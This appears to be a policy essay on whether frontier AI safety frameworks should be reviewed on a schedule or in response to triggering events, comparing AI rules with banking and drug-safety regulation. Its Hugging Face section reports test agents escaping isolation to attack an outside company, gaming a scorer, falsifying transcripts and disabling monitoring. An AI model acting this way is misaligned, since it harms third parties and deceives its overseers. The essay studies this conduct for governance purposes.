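A company might want to release an AI agent for programmers and argue that the risk of cyberattacks is acceptable for three reasons. The agent failed all 20 simulated attacks on well-defended networks, a filter blocked 98% of harmful requests in testing, and only 50 vetted security firms can use the agent without the filter. The company can attach a condition to each claim, so that it must reassess if the agent succeeds in any simulated attack, if the filter blocks less than 95% of harmful requests, or if anyone proposes to admit more firms or relax the vetting.

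Now suppose researchers publish a technique that cuts the filter's success rate to 80%. The company has to reopen that part of the argument and ask whether the other two claims are enough to support the conclusion. It may not need to repeat the 20 simulated attacks, because the technique gave the agent no new ability. In cases like this, event-driven reassessment can take much less work than a full review.

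The method also helps outsiders find missing triggers, which they have little basis for doing from a general list. If they can see the company's argument, they can go through it claim by claim and ask what the company would count as evidence against each. They could then notice, for example, that the company relies on its vetting of customers but has no trigger related to vetting.

OpenAI has adopted the principle, at least on paper. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company documents why a model's risks are acceptable and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. The wording closely follows the EU Code, and the specific duty to update Model Reports covers only models subject to the EU's AI Act. This suggests the regulator's text had some influence on the company's.

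Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

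The events that should trigger a reassessment depend on the argument a safety case makes. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that AI safety cases typically use: the model lacks a dangerous capability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had one, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. A test showing that the model has a dangerous capability undermines the first argument. A broken filter does not affect that argument, but it matters a great deal if the company relies on its safeguards. Evidence that a model tried to escape its test environment would undermine the third argument, even if the attempt failed and nobody outside the company noticed.

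This method's weakness is that people can write conditions only for assumptions they know they have made. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Such an assumption is particularly dangerous because the company then skips the checks that could prove it wrong. A sensible rule would bar companies from using the claim that a model is harmless as a reason not to check that claim. Few frameworks deal with the wider problem of unrecognized risks. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 they examined scored close to zero on commitments to look for such risks.

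### Where to set the threshold

Someone still has to decide how much change is enough. An invented example shows what is at stake. A company makes 100 small updates to a model in a year, of which ten materially raise the risk and 90 do not. After each update, staff run a quick automated test and compare the score with the previous one. Harmless updates leave the score where it was on average, and risky ones raise it by five points on average. The test is noisy, however, so individual results vary around these averages with a standard deviation of two points. If the noise follows the usual bell curve, three possible thresholds give these results:

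| Rise that triggers a full review | Reviews in the year | Needless reviews | Risky updates missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 points | 24 | 14 | 0.7 |
| 4 points | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 points | 3 | 0.1 | 7 |

The sensitive trigger misses almost no risky updates, but most of the reviews it prompts find no problem. The blunt trigger prompts few unnecessary reviews but misses seven in ten risky updates. No threshold removes both errors, because the scores of harmless and risky updates overlap.

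The right threshold depends on how the cost of needless reviews compares with the damage from missed updates. Lowering the threshold from four points to two adds about six reviews for every additional risky update caught, and five of the six are needless. At $200,000 a review, each additional catch costs $1.2 million. On cost alone, this is worth paying if a missed risky update has more than about a one-in-800 chance of leading to $1 billion in damage, the state laws' financial threshold for a catastrophe. Nobody knows the real probability, but the size of the possible loss favours the lower threshold, at least until reviews become so frequent that staff stop taking them seriously.

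A second test can improve the trade-off between needless reviews and missed risky updates. Suppose every two-point rise triggers another quick test, and staff start a full review only if that test also shows such a rise. If the errors in the two tests are independent, the company carries out about two needless full reviews a year and misses 1.3 risky updates, compared with three under the four-point threshold. The EU Code's lighter evaluations can serve as the second test. But a second test doesn't help if it shares a defect with the first, such as failing to give the model the tools that a determined attacker would use. OpenAI accordingly treats a one-time capability test result as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

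The baseline that a trigger uses matters as much as its threshold. Suppose a review is due when a model's score rises by four points, and 12 updates each add one point. A trigger that compares each score with the previous one may never fire. Ignoring noise, it would fire after the fourth update if the baseline were the score from the last full assessment. Using that baseline partly answers the objection from supporters of fixed dates that triggers miss risks that grow in small steps, but only for quantities that someone has chosen to measure.

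Karnofsky's buffer must also cover the time needed to respond. If the danger begins at a score of 60, the model gains five points a month, and the company needs three months to reassess it and strengthen the safeguards, the trigger must be no higher than 45. The EU Code calls for signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, which gives them a basis for this calculation.

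### Who writes the list

Critics can reply that this all assumes the developer wants to find out. A company that chooses its own triggers can pick ones that rarely occur, or describe them so loosely that it never has to admit one has occurred. There is good evidence for this worry. Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including a pause in development.

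OpenAI uses similar language in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it says it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations at appropriate trigger points. The framework's paraphrase of one of the EU Code's exceptions is also broader than the original. The Code lets a company skip a six-monthly update on the ground that the model is unchanged only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have all stayed the same. OpenAI's version mentions only capabilities, so a model with new tools but the same underlying abilities could qualify under OpenAI's text but not under the Code's. OpenAI has a separate trigger for integrations that materially increase risk, which may cover such a case, but the company decides what is material.

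The usual reply is that a regulator can write the list. Karnofsky argued in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not be enough on their own and that governments should eventually enforce those that had proved practical. The EU Code partly does this. The discrepancy in OpenAI's document shows why this helps, because the AI Office can compare the company's wording with a text the company did not write, while California's regulators have no such list.

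An official list of triggers stops a developer from leaving out changed capabilities, but the developer can still decide that a particular change was not "material". Regulators can limit this discretion by preferring triggers that require little judgement, such as the theft of model weights, a first connection to the internet, or a move from research to staff use. Capability results will always need more interpretation, so a law could require the company to set a numerical threshold in advance and explain any decision not to act when a result crosses it. A general list will also omit dangers specific to one model. The conditions in the company's own risk assessment can fill some of those gaps, as long as they supplement the regulator's list rather than replace it.

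## Whether scheduled reviews change anything

Critics of fixed dates expect box-ticking, where someone at the company rereads last year's safety framework, decides that it still looks reasonable, and leaves it unchanged. The American state laws have produced almost no evidence either way, because only California's is in force and its first year ends on 31 December 2026. Better evidence comes from the revisions developers have already made to their frameworks, and from older industries where outsiders have checked companies on a schedule for years.

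### What a yearly review leaves behind

When its framework is due for review, one developer might bring its specialists together for six weeks, compare every threshold with the latest test results, and conclude that nothing needs to change. At another, a lawyer might reread the framework in an afternoon and reach the same conclusion. Both would arguably have met the yearly duty in California's SB 53, which requires an update only "as appropriate", and in both cases the public would see an unchanged document online.

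Nothing else in that section of SB 53 would expose a company that quietly skipped its review. The ban on false statements about compliance would apply to a company that announced a review it never held, but not to one that said nothing. The five-year record-keeping rule covers only the passages a company redacts from documents it publishes, so the section doesn't require notes of the review. An investigator could question staff but would have no required record of the review to request.

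Zhu collected frameworks from 12 developers for *Silent Revision*, and five of those developers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia) had published only one version. Four of those versions date from February 2025 and Magic's from July 2024. Some of these companies may not train models large enough to come under SB 53, and this doesn't show that any of them has neglected a duty. But an outsider looking at an 18-month-old framework cannot tell whether the company reviewed it carefully, reviewed it carelessly or forgot about it.

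The EU sets a stricter standard for leaving a framework unchanged. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art", which is hard to claim for a year-old document in this field.

However, if a framework assessment leads to no change in the text, the company keeps the assessment to itself. Suppose an assessment shows that staff released three models before finishing the required tests. The company plans how to prevent a repeat, but the framework's rules were fine, so it leaves them unchanged and sends the Office nothing. A list of broken rules, with the reasons, is probably what a regulator would most want to read. The Office can ask for the company's records, but the company may wait until then to compile them. Whether anyone outside the company learns of the broken rules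 therefore depends largely on whether the Office thinks to ask.

### What happens when frameworks do change

Zhu studied the reviews and rewrites that left a record. Seven of the 12 developers had published at least two versions of their framework. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and tracked 710 commitments across them, such as a promise to test for a particular danger or to let outsiders examine a model. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, the threshold or trigger, who had to act, how firmly the company was bound, what it would disclose, or what followed from a test result.

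Zhu then checked whether a reader could have learned of each material change from the company's own account of the revision, usually a changelog or announcement. For some changes, the company stated what had changed and in which direction. For others, it named only the general area, for example by mentioning new safeguard requirements without saying that they were looser. It left the remaining changes out of its account.

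xAI published no account of any of its revisions, which left eight pairs and 392 material changes. The companies' accounts omitted 118 of these entirely and gave only the general area of another 134. The stricter measure counts both groups as silent:

(118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

The lenient measure counts only the complete omissions, which gives 118 / 392, or 30%.

Several of the changes concern the timing rules discussed earlier. When Anthropic replaced its fourfold trigger with regular Risk Reports, it announced the new schedule without mentioning that it had removed the old trigger. Naver dropped its rule requiring a new evaluation after a sixfold rise in performance, and disclosed the change in its press release. In 2023, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. By 2025, only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation remained, and OpenAI did not mention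 the difference in any of the 12 items in its changelog.

Meta's 2026 revision made 81 material changes and Anthropic's made 86, which counts against the simplest version of the box-ticking charge, that companies only update the date. It is more worrying that 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all 12 pairs (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That percentage excludes the 173 new commitments that companies added.

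Weakening a commitment is sometimes reasonable. If a company dropped a promised test because it turned out to measure nothing useful, that would still count as a removal in Zhu's data. The study also cannot show which revisions came from a scheduled review and which from a scandal, a new model or a new law, and it leaves out reviews that ended without a revision.

Companies were also less open about loosening their rules than about tightening them. On the strict measure, 70% of weakened commitments were silent, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. On the lenient measure, the gap nearly disappears, at 33% and 30%. Companies seem willing to mention the area in which they loosened a rule, but often don't say that they loosened it. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to mislead, and notes that changelog writers may be most eager to describe what they have added.

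SB 53's requirement to justify material modifications has not obviously helped. The strict rate was 60% for the three pairs completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. This comparison can't support a conclusion about the law's effect, because only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both periods. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The difference between the two periods therefore depends heavily on which other companies happened to revise their frameworks in 2026.

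The study has other weaknesses. Claude models did much of the coding, and Zhu was the only human who checked it. When two further Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, they agreed closely with the final codes on which changes were material, but their agreement on whether the company had announced those changes fell below the level researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions.

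The 30% figure deserves particular caution because it stood at 53% until Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and moved many of them from "silent" to "partially announced". The strict figure barely moved, from 67% to 64%, but counting by framework section instead of by individual commitment lowers it to 49%. Zhu has no comparable figures for other regulated industries, so nobody knows whether frontier AI developers are unusually bad at announcing changes. Still, it is fairly safe to conclude that a reader who relies on a company's own summary will miss a large share of what changed.

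### How a legal minimum slowed a review

One change in Zhu's appendix concerns the review schedule. The first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) committed the company to "an explicit discussion" every six months on how the framework might need to improve. The February 2026 version commits it to one at least every 12 months. The changelog describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Zhu classed the change as only partially announced, because readers cannot tell from the word "adjusting" that the reviews became less frequent.

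SB 53 and the EU Code both allow at most 12 months between reviews, so Microsoft already complied when it reviewed its framework twice a year. No law required it to slow down, but it seems to have adopted the legal minimum frequency as its target.

Microsoft also gave up a more important six-monthly commitment. Its framework starts with a quick check that uses general benchmarks, in areas such as reasoning and software engineering, to pick out models that might be dangerous. A deeper assessment then establishes whether a model has a dangerous capability and how serious it is. In 2025 Microsoft promised to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months. Under the 2026 version it repeats the assessment only if the deployed model's risk profile changes materially, for instance because customers can now fine-tune the model. The changelog gives "emerging industry standards" as the reason.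 Microsoft has in effect replaced a fixed schedule with a trigger, and its own staff decide whether the trigger has occurred.

Other parts of the framework became stricter. Microsoft kept the quick check every six months and now also runs it after post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour. It now promises to publish material revisions within 30 days, rather than only "where appropriate". It also added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks, but has not yet set thresholds for either and is still working out how to assess them. In the changelog, Microsoft calls the revision a "one year update" following the new laws and the EU Code. A scheduled review combined with new legal duties can evidently produce real additions.

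This is one company, and it might have relaxed its schedule anyway and used the law as a convenient explanation. The harm from holding fewer discussions is hard to judge, because outsiders never knew whether the six-monthly ones took place or achieved anything. Losing the regular deep assessments probably matters more. In Europe, the Code's six-monthly Model Reports may make up for some of that loss, though the requirement has exceptions.

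Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring a company that lengthens an interval to explain why the longer gap is safe. SB 53 already requires a justification for a material modification but sets no standard for that justification. Microsoft's reference to regulatory obligations explains why the company may wait a year but not why that is soon enough.

### What bank regulators found

American banks have a much longer history of writing safety plans on a schedule. After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, Congress required large financial companies to prepare resolution plans, often called living wills, which describe how each company could go through bankruptcy without endangering the wider financial system. A 2011 rule made the plans due every year. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review them.

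The regulators sort the problems they find into deficiencies, which could make a plan unworkable, and less severe shortcomings. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted both. GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025) gives these figures for the most important American and foreign banks:

| Plans from | US banks: shortcomings | US banks: deficiencies | Foreign banks: shortcomings | Foreign banks: deficiencies |
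|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2013/2014 | 58 | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| 2015 | 25 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017/2018 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 2019/2020 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2023 | 4 | 0 | No plan or feedback | No plan or feedback |

Regulators found 147 weaknesses in these banks' plans up to 2015 and only 24 in all the later rounds. Officials told GAO that the plans had "matured" as companies refined their strategies and dealt with vulnerabilities. That explanation is reasonable, but the drop could also mean that banks had learned what examiners wanted to read, or that examiners had become easier to satisfy.

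Evidence from outside the plans is mixed. When GAO interviewed companies for *Resolution Plans* (2016), those with at least $100 billion in nonbank assets generally reported that planning had improved some of their operations, while smaller ones reported few benefits. For a research office in the US Treasury, Bright, Glasserman and colleagues examined the published parts of the plans in *What Can We Learn from Publicly Available Data in Banks' Living Wills* (2016) and found no sign that banks had made their operations less complex. They also found that the published parts had too little information to show whether the banks could go through bankruptcy without extraordinary government support. GAO noted in 2016 that no company had yet used its plan in a real bankruptcy, which is the only full test.

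Still, the pattern suggests that the regulators' response mattered. In the 2015 round, they found deficiencies in the plans of five of the largest American banks, and in the next round they found none at those banks. A bank with a deficient plan must submit a revised one, and can face tighter requirements if regulators jointly judge its plan not credible. A company that reviews its frontier AI framework each year faces no such pressure, because it need not submit the review to anyone who could reject it. The banking record is therefore better evidence for scheduled reviews that an outside body can reject than for reviews that a company conducts alone.

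That outside reader is also a large part of why the yearly cycle broke down. GAO found in 2016 that the regulators took nine months on average to review a plan, while companies needed up to three months for internal approval. A bank that filed its plan on 1 July would typically receive comments around the following 1 April, when it might already have to send the next year's plan to its board, leaving no time to act on the comments. One regulator thought companies should ideally have six months to act on them, and GAO recommended either moving to a two-year cycle or allowing at least six months.

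The regulators gave the largest banks an extra year to file in 2016, and made longer intervals permanent in the Federal Register's *Resolution Plans Required* (2019). The largest American banks now file every two years and other covered companies every three. The Federal Reserve's chairman, Jerome Powell, said the change was meant to match the requirements better to each firm's risks, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Agencies Adopt Final Rule Revising Resolution Plan Requirements* (2019). He added that the largest firms had recently been filing every two years anyway. The FDIC's fact sheet, *Amendments to Joint Resolution Plan Rule*, describes the change as reducing "frequency, not rigor".

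The banks' experience is a warning against having regulators read and answer every review unless they can do so quickly. Otherwise, companies will be writing the next review before they have absorbed the comments on the last one. Frequent internal reviews avoid this problem because a frontier developer reviewing its own framework does not have to wait nine months for a regulator's comments.

### How people behave when they expect an inspection

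Even a review with a demanding reader can be misleading if people behave well only while it lasts. Homewood and colleagues worried about this, and studies of health care suggest they were right to.

Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski examined payroll records from American nursing homes in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (2019). Staffing rose before and during the homes' yearly inspections and fell again afterwards. The inspections are unannounced, but inspectors must return within a set period, so managers can tell roughly when the next visit is due.

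Unannounced inspections do not solve the whole problem, because people also change their behaviour once an inspector arrives. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) found that 7.03% of Medicare patients admitted during an inspection week died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. The difference is small, but it suggests that staff took more care while being watched and then returned to their old habits.

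Unannounced visits do not necessarily uncover more problems than announced ones. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers et al., 2017) describes a trial that randomly assigned Danish hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections. The unannounced inspections were no better at detecting failures to meet accreditation standards. One possible reason is that many such failures, like missing procedures or poor training, are hard to fix in the few weeks before an announced visit.

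How far this applies to an AI company depends on what the reviewer examines. If an evaluator spends the first week of March watching how staff approve risky experiments, staff can be unusually careful that week. If the evaluator instead reads the approval records for the previous 12 months, a careful week in March makes little difference. The EU Code's framework assessment is of the second kind, because it covers the whole period since the last one. Staff could still fail to record a departure from the framework, or edit the records before anyone reads them. Automatic logs that staff cannot edit would make both harder.

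### Making reviews harder to fake

The easiest improvement would be to require a short, dated statement after every review, even one that changes nothing. The statement could list the evidence the reviewers considered and the changes they rejected, and explain why they rejected them. A lawyer who reviewed the framework in an afternoon would then have to describe that work accurately or break the ban on false statements.

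Prescribing what a review must contain, as the EU Code does, goes further by forcing a company to ask questions it might prefer to avoid. The question about broken rules is probably the most useful, because a company can answer it with facts rather than opinions about whether its framework is "adequate". But companies may develop standard answers and copy them from one year to the next. A regulator can spot copying by comparing successive assessments, but only if companies have to submit them. Requiring signatories to send the AI Office every framework assessment would be a modest change, since few companies are likely to be covered.

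Zhu proposes that when a review changes the framework, the company list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would also satisfy the proposal. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest one. The one Zhu checked showed all five material changes, two of which the company's written summaries left unclear. But it also marked unimportant edits, and readers could not tell from it whether two of the material changes strengthened or weakened the commitment. A company could bury an important change among hundreds of trivial ones, so the list is the better requirement, and the redline is a useful check on it.

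The duty should cover every replacement of the published text, whether or not the company calls it a new version. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version number. In one of them, Meta had deleted the words that applied its framework to models that match but do not exceed the capabilities of the frontier.

An outside audit, like the one Illinois will require, is much less effective if the auditor reads only the current framework. A company that quietly dropped a promise in June would pass an audit in December, because the current framework would no longer include that promise. Auditors therefore need the earlier versions and the list of changes. To deal with a company that reviews its rules every year and steadily weakens them, they also need permission to criticise the framework itself, which the Illinois law does not clearly give them.

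Random timing is the obvious answer to review-time behaviour, but it can work only when someone outside the company conducts the review, and it prevents the preparation that a fixed date allows. An auditor could keep most of that benefit by arriving on a known date and choosing at random which parts of the past year to examine. For example, the company might learn on the morning of the audit that it must produce every safety approval from the second week of February, the third week of June and the last week of October.

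## Whether triggers are noticed and acted on

An event leads to a reassessment only if people detect it, judge it serious enough to count, and report it to those who can order a reassessment, who must then order one. The law may also require a report to a regulator. A yearly review doesn't require anyone to detect, judge or report an event.

A reassessment process can be unreliable even if each step is fairly reliable. Suppose that after an event, each of the other four steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the rest. A reassessment then follows 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time. At 80% per step, it follows 41% of the time, and to reach 90% overall, each step would have to succeed more than 97% of the time. In practice the steps aren't independent. A company that is careless about one is probably careless about the others, so failures would tend to cluster in the worst-run companies.

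### Who gains from a broken link

Monitoring takes money and computing power, and a badly written law can discourage it further. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), legal researchers Arnold and Llerena argue that if a company must report only what its risk assessments turn up, and no law sets a minimum standard for those assessments, it has a reason to do fewer of them or make them less rigorous.

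The people who judge whether an event matters are often those whose work would stop if it did, and they may be interpreting rules that their own company wrote. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required once a model reached the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). Both sides accepted that the model had reached the threshold but disagreed about what the company then had to do.

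People who notice a trigger can also have reasons not to report it or act on it. A report to a regulator can become evidence in a lawsuit, and an engineer who halts an expensive training run over a false alarm may get little credit for it. Managers can also fix the immediate fault and carry on without considering what it implies about the wider risk, and something close to this happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

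### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI turned off some of the usual safeguards on several of its models to measure accurately how good they were at cyberattacks. It meant to keep the AI agents in the tests isolated from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored.

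OpenAI staff had several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May, during training. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have, and an agent using a message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to agents using a message board and decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

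On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal software service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, repaired the service, and allowed the evaluations to resume. The repair happened to wipe the message board, which the leaders handling the incident did not know existed. By 8 July the agents had built another, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected the alert to the breach the next day.

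The failures therefore came mostly after detection. People at OpenAI saw relevant signs in May and June but underestimated them or didn't pass them to the right colleagues. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs should have prompted a faster response.

Detection was also patchy. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may overstate how well the software would have worked at the time, because OpenAI made the estimate after using hindsight to improve its monitoring techniques.

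AI agents can also interfere with the records that detection depends on. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsified passages in which an agent had disguised the command it ran. In October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to an Associated Press report by Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

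### What followed, and who required it

OpenAI and state officials moved quickly once the incident was public. Pennsylvania was one of 15 states that asked the company for answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama's attorney general went further and issued a subpoena, which the office announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California later issued a subpoena and filed a lawsuit, and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the dates of both.

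| Date in 2026 | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role | Voluntary, on California's reading of SB 53 |
| 29 July to 16 August | Investigators from METR and Redwood Research spend six days at OpenAI, over three visits | Voluntary |
| August | A coalition of 15 states demands information | Request |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes a pause of about two weeks in some training; it also decides to rewrite its Preparedness Framework | Voluntary |
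| 24 August | Alabama announces its subpoena | State's general powers |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | Voluntary |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models after another model gains internet access | Voluntary |
| 30 September | California serves its subpoena | State's general powers |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance law |
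| 18 November | OpenAI publishes a policy with a safety review at each stage of a model's life | Voluntary |

No AI-specific law is known to have required any of these steps. They may not have been entirely voluntary, because SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, and a pause might be part of following the one OpenAI wrote for itself.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's emergency office said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had been hurt, so only the act's clause on deception could have applied.

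Arnold and Llerena examined that clause's conditions in July and found each one uncertain. They thought the clause's exclusion for tests arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED disagreed, saying the act expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. On deception, Arnold and Llerena noted that outsiders did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

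The outside investigators partly answered that question on 26 August by reporting the falsified transcripts. This strengthens the case that the agents used deception, though they seem to have been trying to fool the test's automated scorer. The clause also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is still hard to show because the attack injured nobody and its link to a future catastrophe is indirect. A regulator would need a full investigation to decide whether the company had to file a short report, which defeats much of the report's purpose. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their 72-hour deadline wouldn't have helped.

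The EU Code's wording fits the incident better. It lists cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that a signatory must report within five days of learning of its model's involvement, so this report would have been due by 25 July. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution. The Code may not cover a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, although it applies the reporting duty to the entire model lifecycle.

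California's lawsuit against OpenAI partly concerns undisclosed incidents. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, adds that the state accuses the company of withholding the full set of incidents even from its investigators. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. If the numbers are right, the public learned of at most about a third of the incidents that the company knew about.

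### What a yearly review alone would have done

Under SB 53, OpenAI's first yearly framework review was due by 31 December 2026, more than five months after the break-in. A company relying on that date alone could legally have resumed the same tests in August and waited until late December to consider the break-in. A review in early June could have found the late-May observations, but only if the reviewers had asked for records of unusual behaviour, which the act does not require.

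Still, a good scheduled review could have found that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover certain internal evaluations. No trigger would have caught this gap because it was not an event. It existed throughout the spring, and anyone who had asked for a list of unmonitored activities could have found it. Charnock and colleagues describe a review of this kind at Anthropic in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the company's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The incident is therefore strong evidence against a yearly review that only examines a document, but much weaker evidence against regular inspection of the safeguards themselves.

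### Europe's duty to assess before a launch

The closest legal parallel is Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The company decides which features meet that description, but launches are public, so an official who notices a new feature can ask for the assessment.

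The European Commission acted quickly on TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos. On 22 April 2024, soon after the app appeared in France and Spain, the Commission opened proceedings because it suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the app's risks before launching it, including addiction among children. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. It then promised to withdraw them from the EU, and the Commission made that promise legally binding on 5 August.

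The case of Grok, the AI chatbot built into the social network X, is less encouraging. The Commission opened proceedings on 26 January 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, some of which may amount to child sexual abuse material. The Commission is examining whether X failed to carry out and submit a separate risk assessment before deploying Grok functions with a critical impact on X's risks. It is also examining whether X properly assessed and reduced those risks. Opening a case does not establish a breach, and the Digital Services Act sets no deadline for a decision.

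According to the Commission, X had been adding Grok functions since 2024, so at least one yearly assessment had also fallen due before the case began. If the suspicions are right, neither the yearly deadline nor the trigger led X to assess the risks in time, and officials acted only after the images had spread. But the Commission had a specific duty that it could enforce against X, while California's emergency office had nothing comparable in July. A launch trigger would not have covered the Hugging Face attack either, because the attack happened during internal tests.

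### How much goes unreported in medicine

Nobody can yet measure how many reportable events AI developers miss or conceal. Medicine has much better figures because doctors in many countries have long reported harmful drug reactions to national authorities.

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reports authorities or manufacturers received with the number of reactions researchers found by more thorough methods, such as closely monitoring hospital patients. In the median study, 94% of the reactions that researchers found had not been reported, and the middle half of the studies fell between 82% and 98%. In the 19 studies that looked at particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

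In *Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras (2009) reviewed 45 studies of why health professionals don't report adverse drug reactions. The belief that only severe reactions need reporting appeared in 95% of the studies, and the fear of looking ridiculous for reporting a mere suspicion appeared in 72%. These reasons resemble those in accounts of OpenAI's June alert.

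The 94% figure from drug reporting doesn't show that AI developers hide the same share of their incidents. A busy doctor sees one patient with a rash, can't be sure that the drug caused it, and usually faces no penalty for not reporting it. A frontier developer has security staff, detailed logs, and a legal duty to report at least some incidents. But the developer is reporting a problem with its own product, while the doctor is reporting a problem with another company's.

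Drug manufacturers are a better comparison, because they too must report on their own products. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined about 1.6 million reports that manufacturers had to send to the US Food and Drug Administration within 15 days, the same period that SB 53 allows. About 10% arrived late, and reports were more likely to be late when the patient had died. The study covers only events that companies eventually reported, so it doesn't measure how many went unreported. It does suggest that companies with specialist staff and a firm legal duty to report still fail in a substantial minority of cases.

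Missing reports may also do more damage with AI than with drugs. When a million people take a drug, regulators can often spot a pattern from reports of a small fraction of the cases. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so one unreported escape from a test environment might be the only warning of its kind that year. Unlike a drug, an AI system can also tamper with the record of what it did, as some of OpenAI's agents did with their transcripts.

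### Making silence harder

Supporters of triggers accept that the steps between noticing an event and acting on it can fail. They propose having fewer steps, starting with listed events that need little judgement. If a law had required an internal reassessment whenever a model reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated, the observation in late May would have triggered one about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. This example relies on hindsight, but the danger was already known. Anthropic's Mythos model had escaped from an isolated system in April after a researcher dared it to try, as KQED notes.

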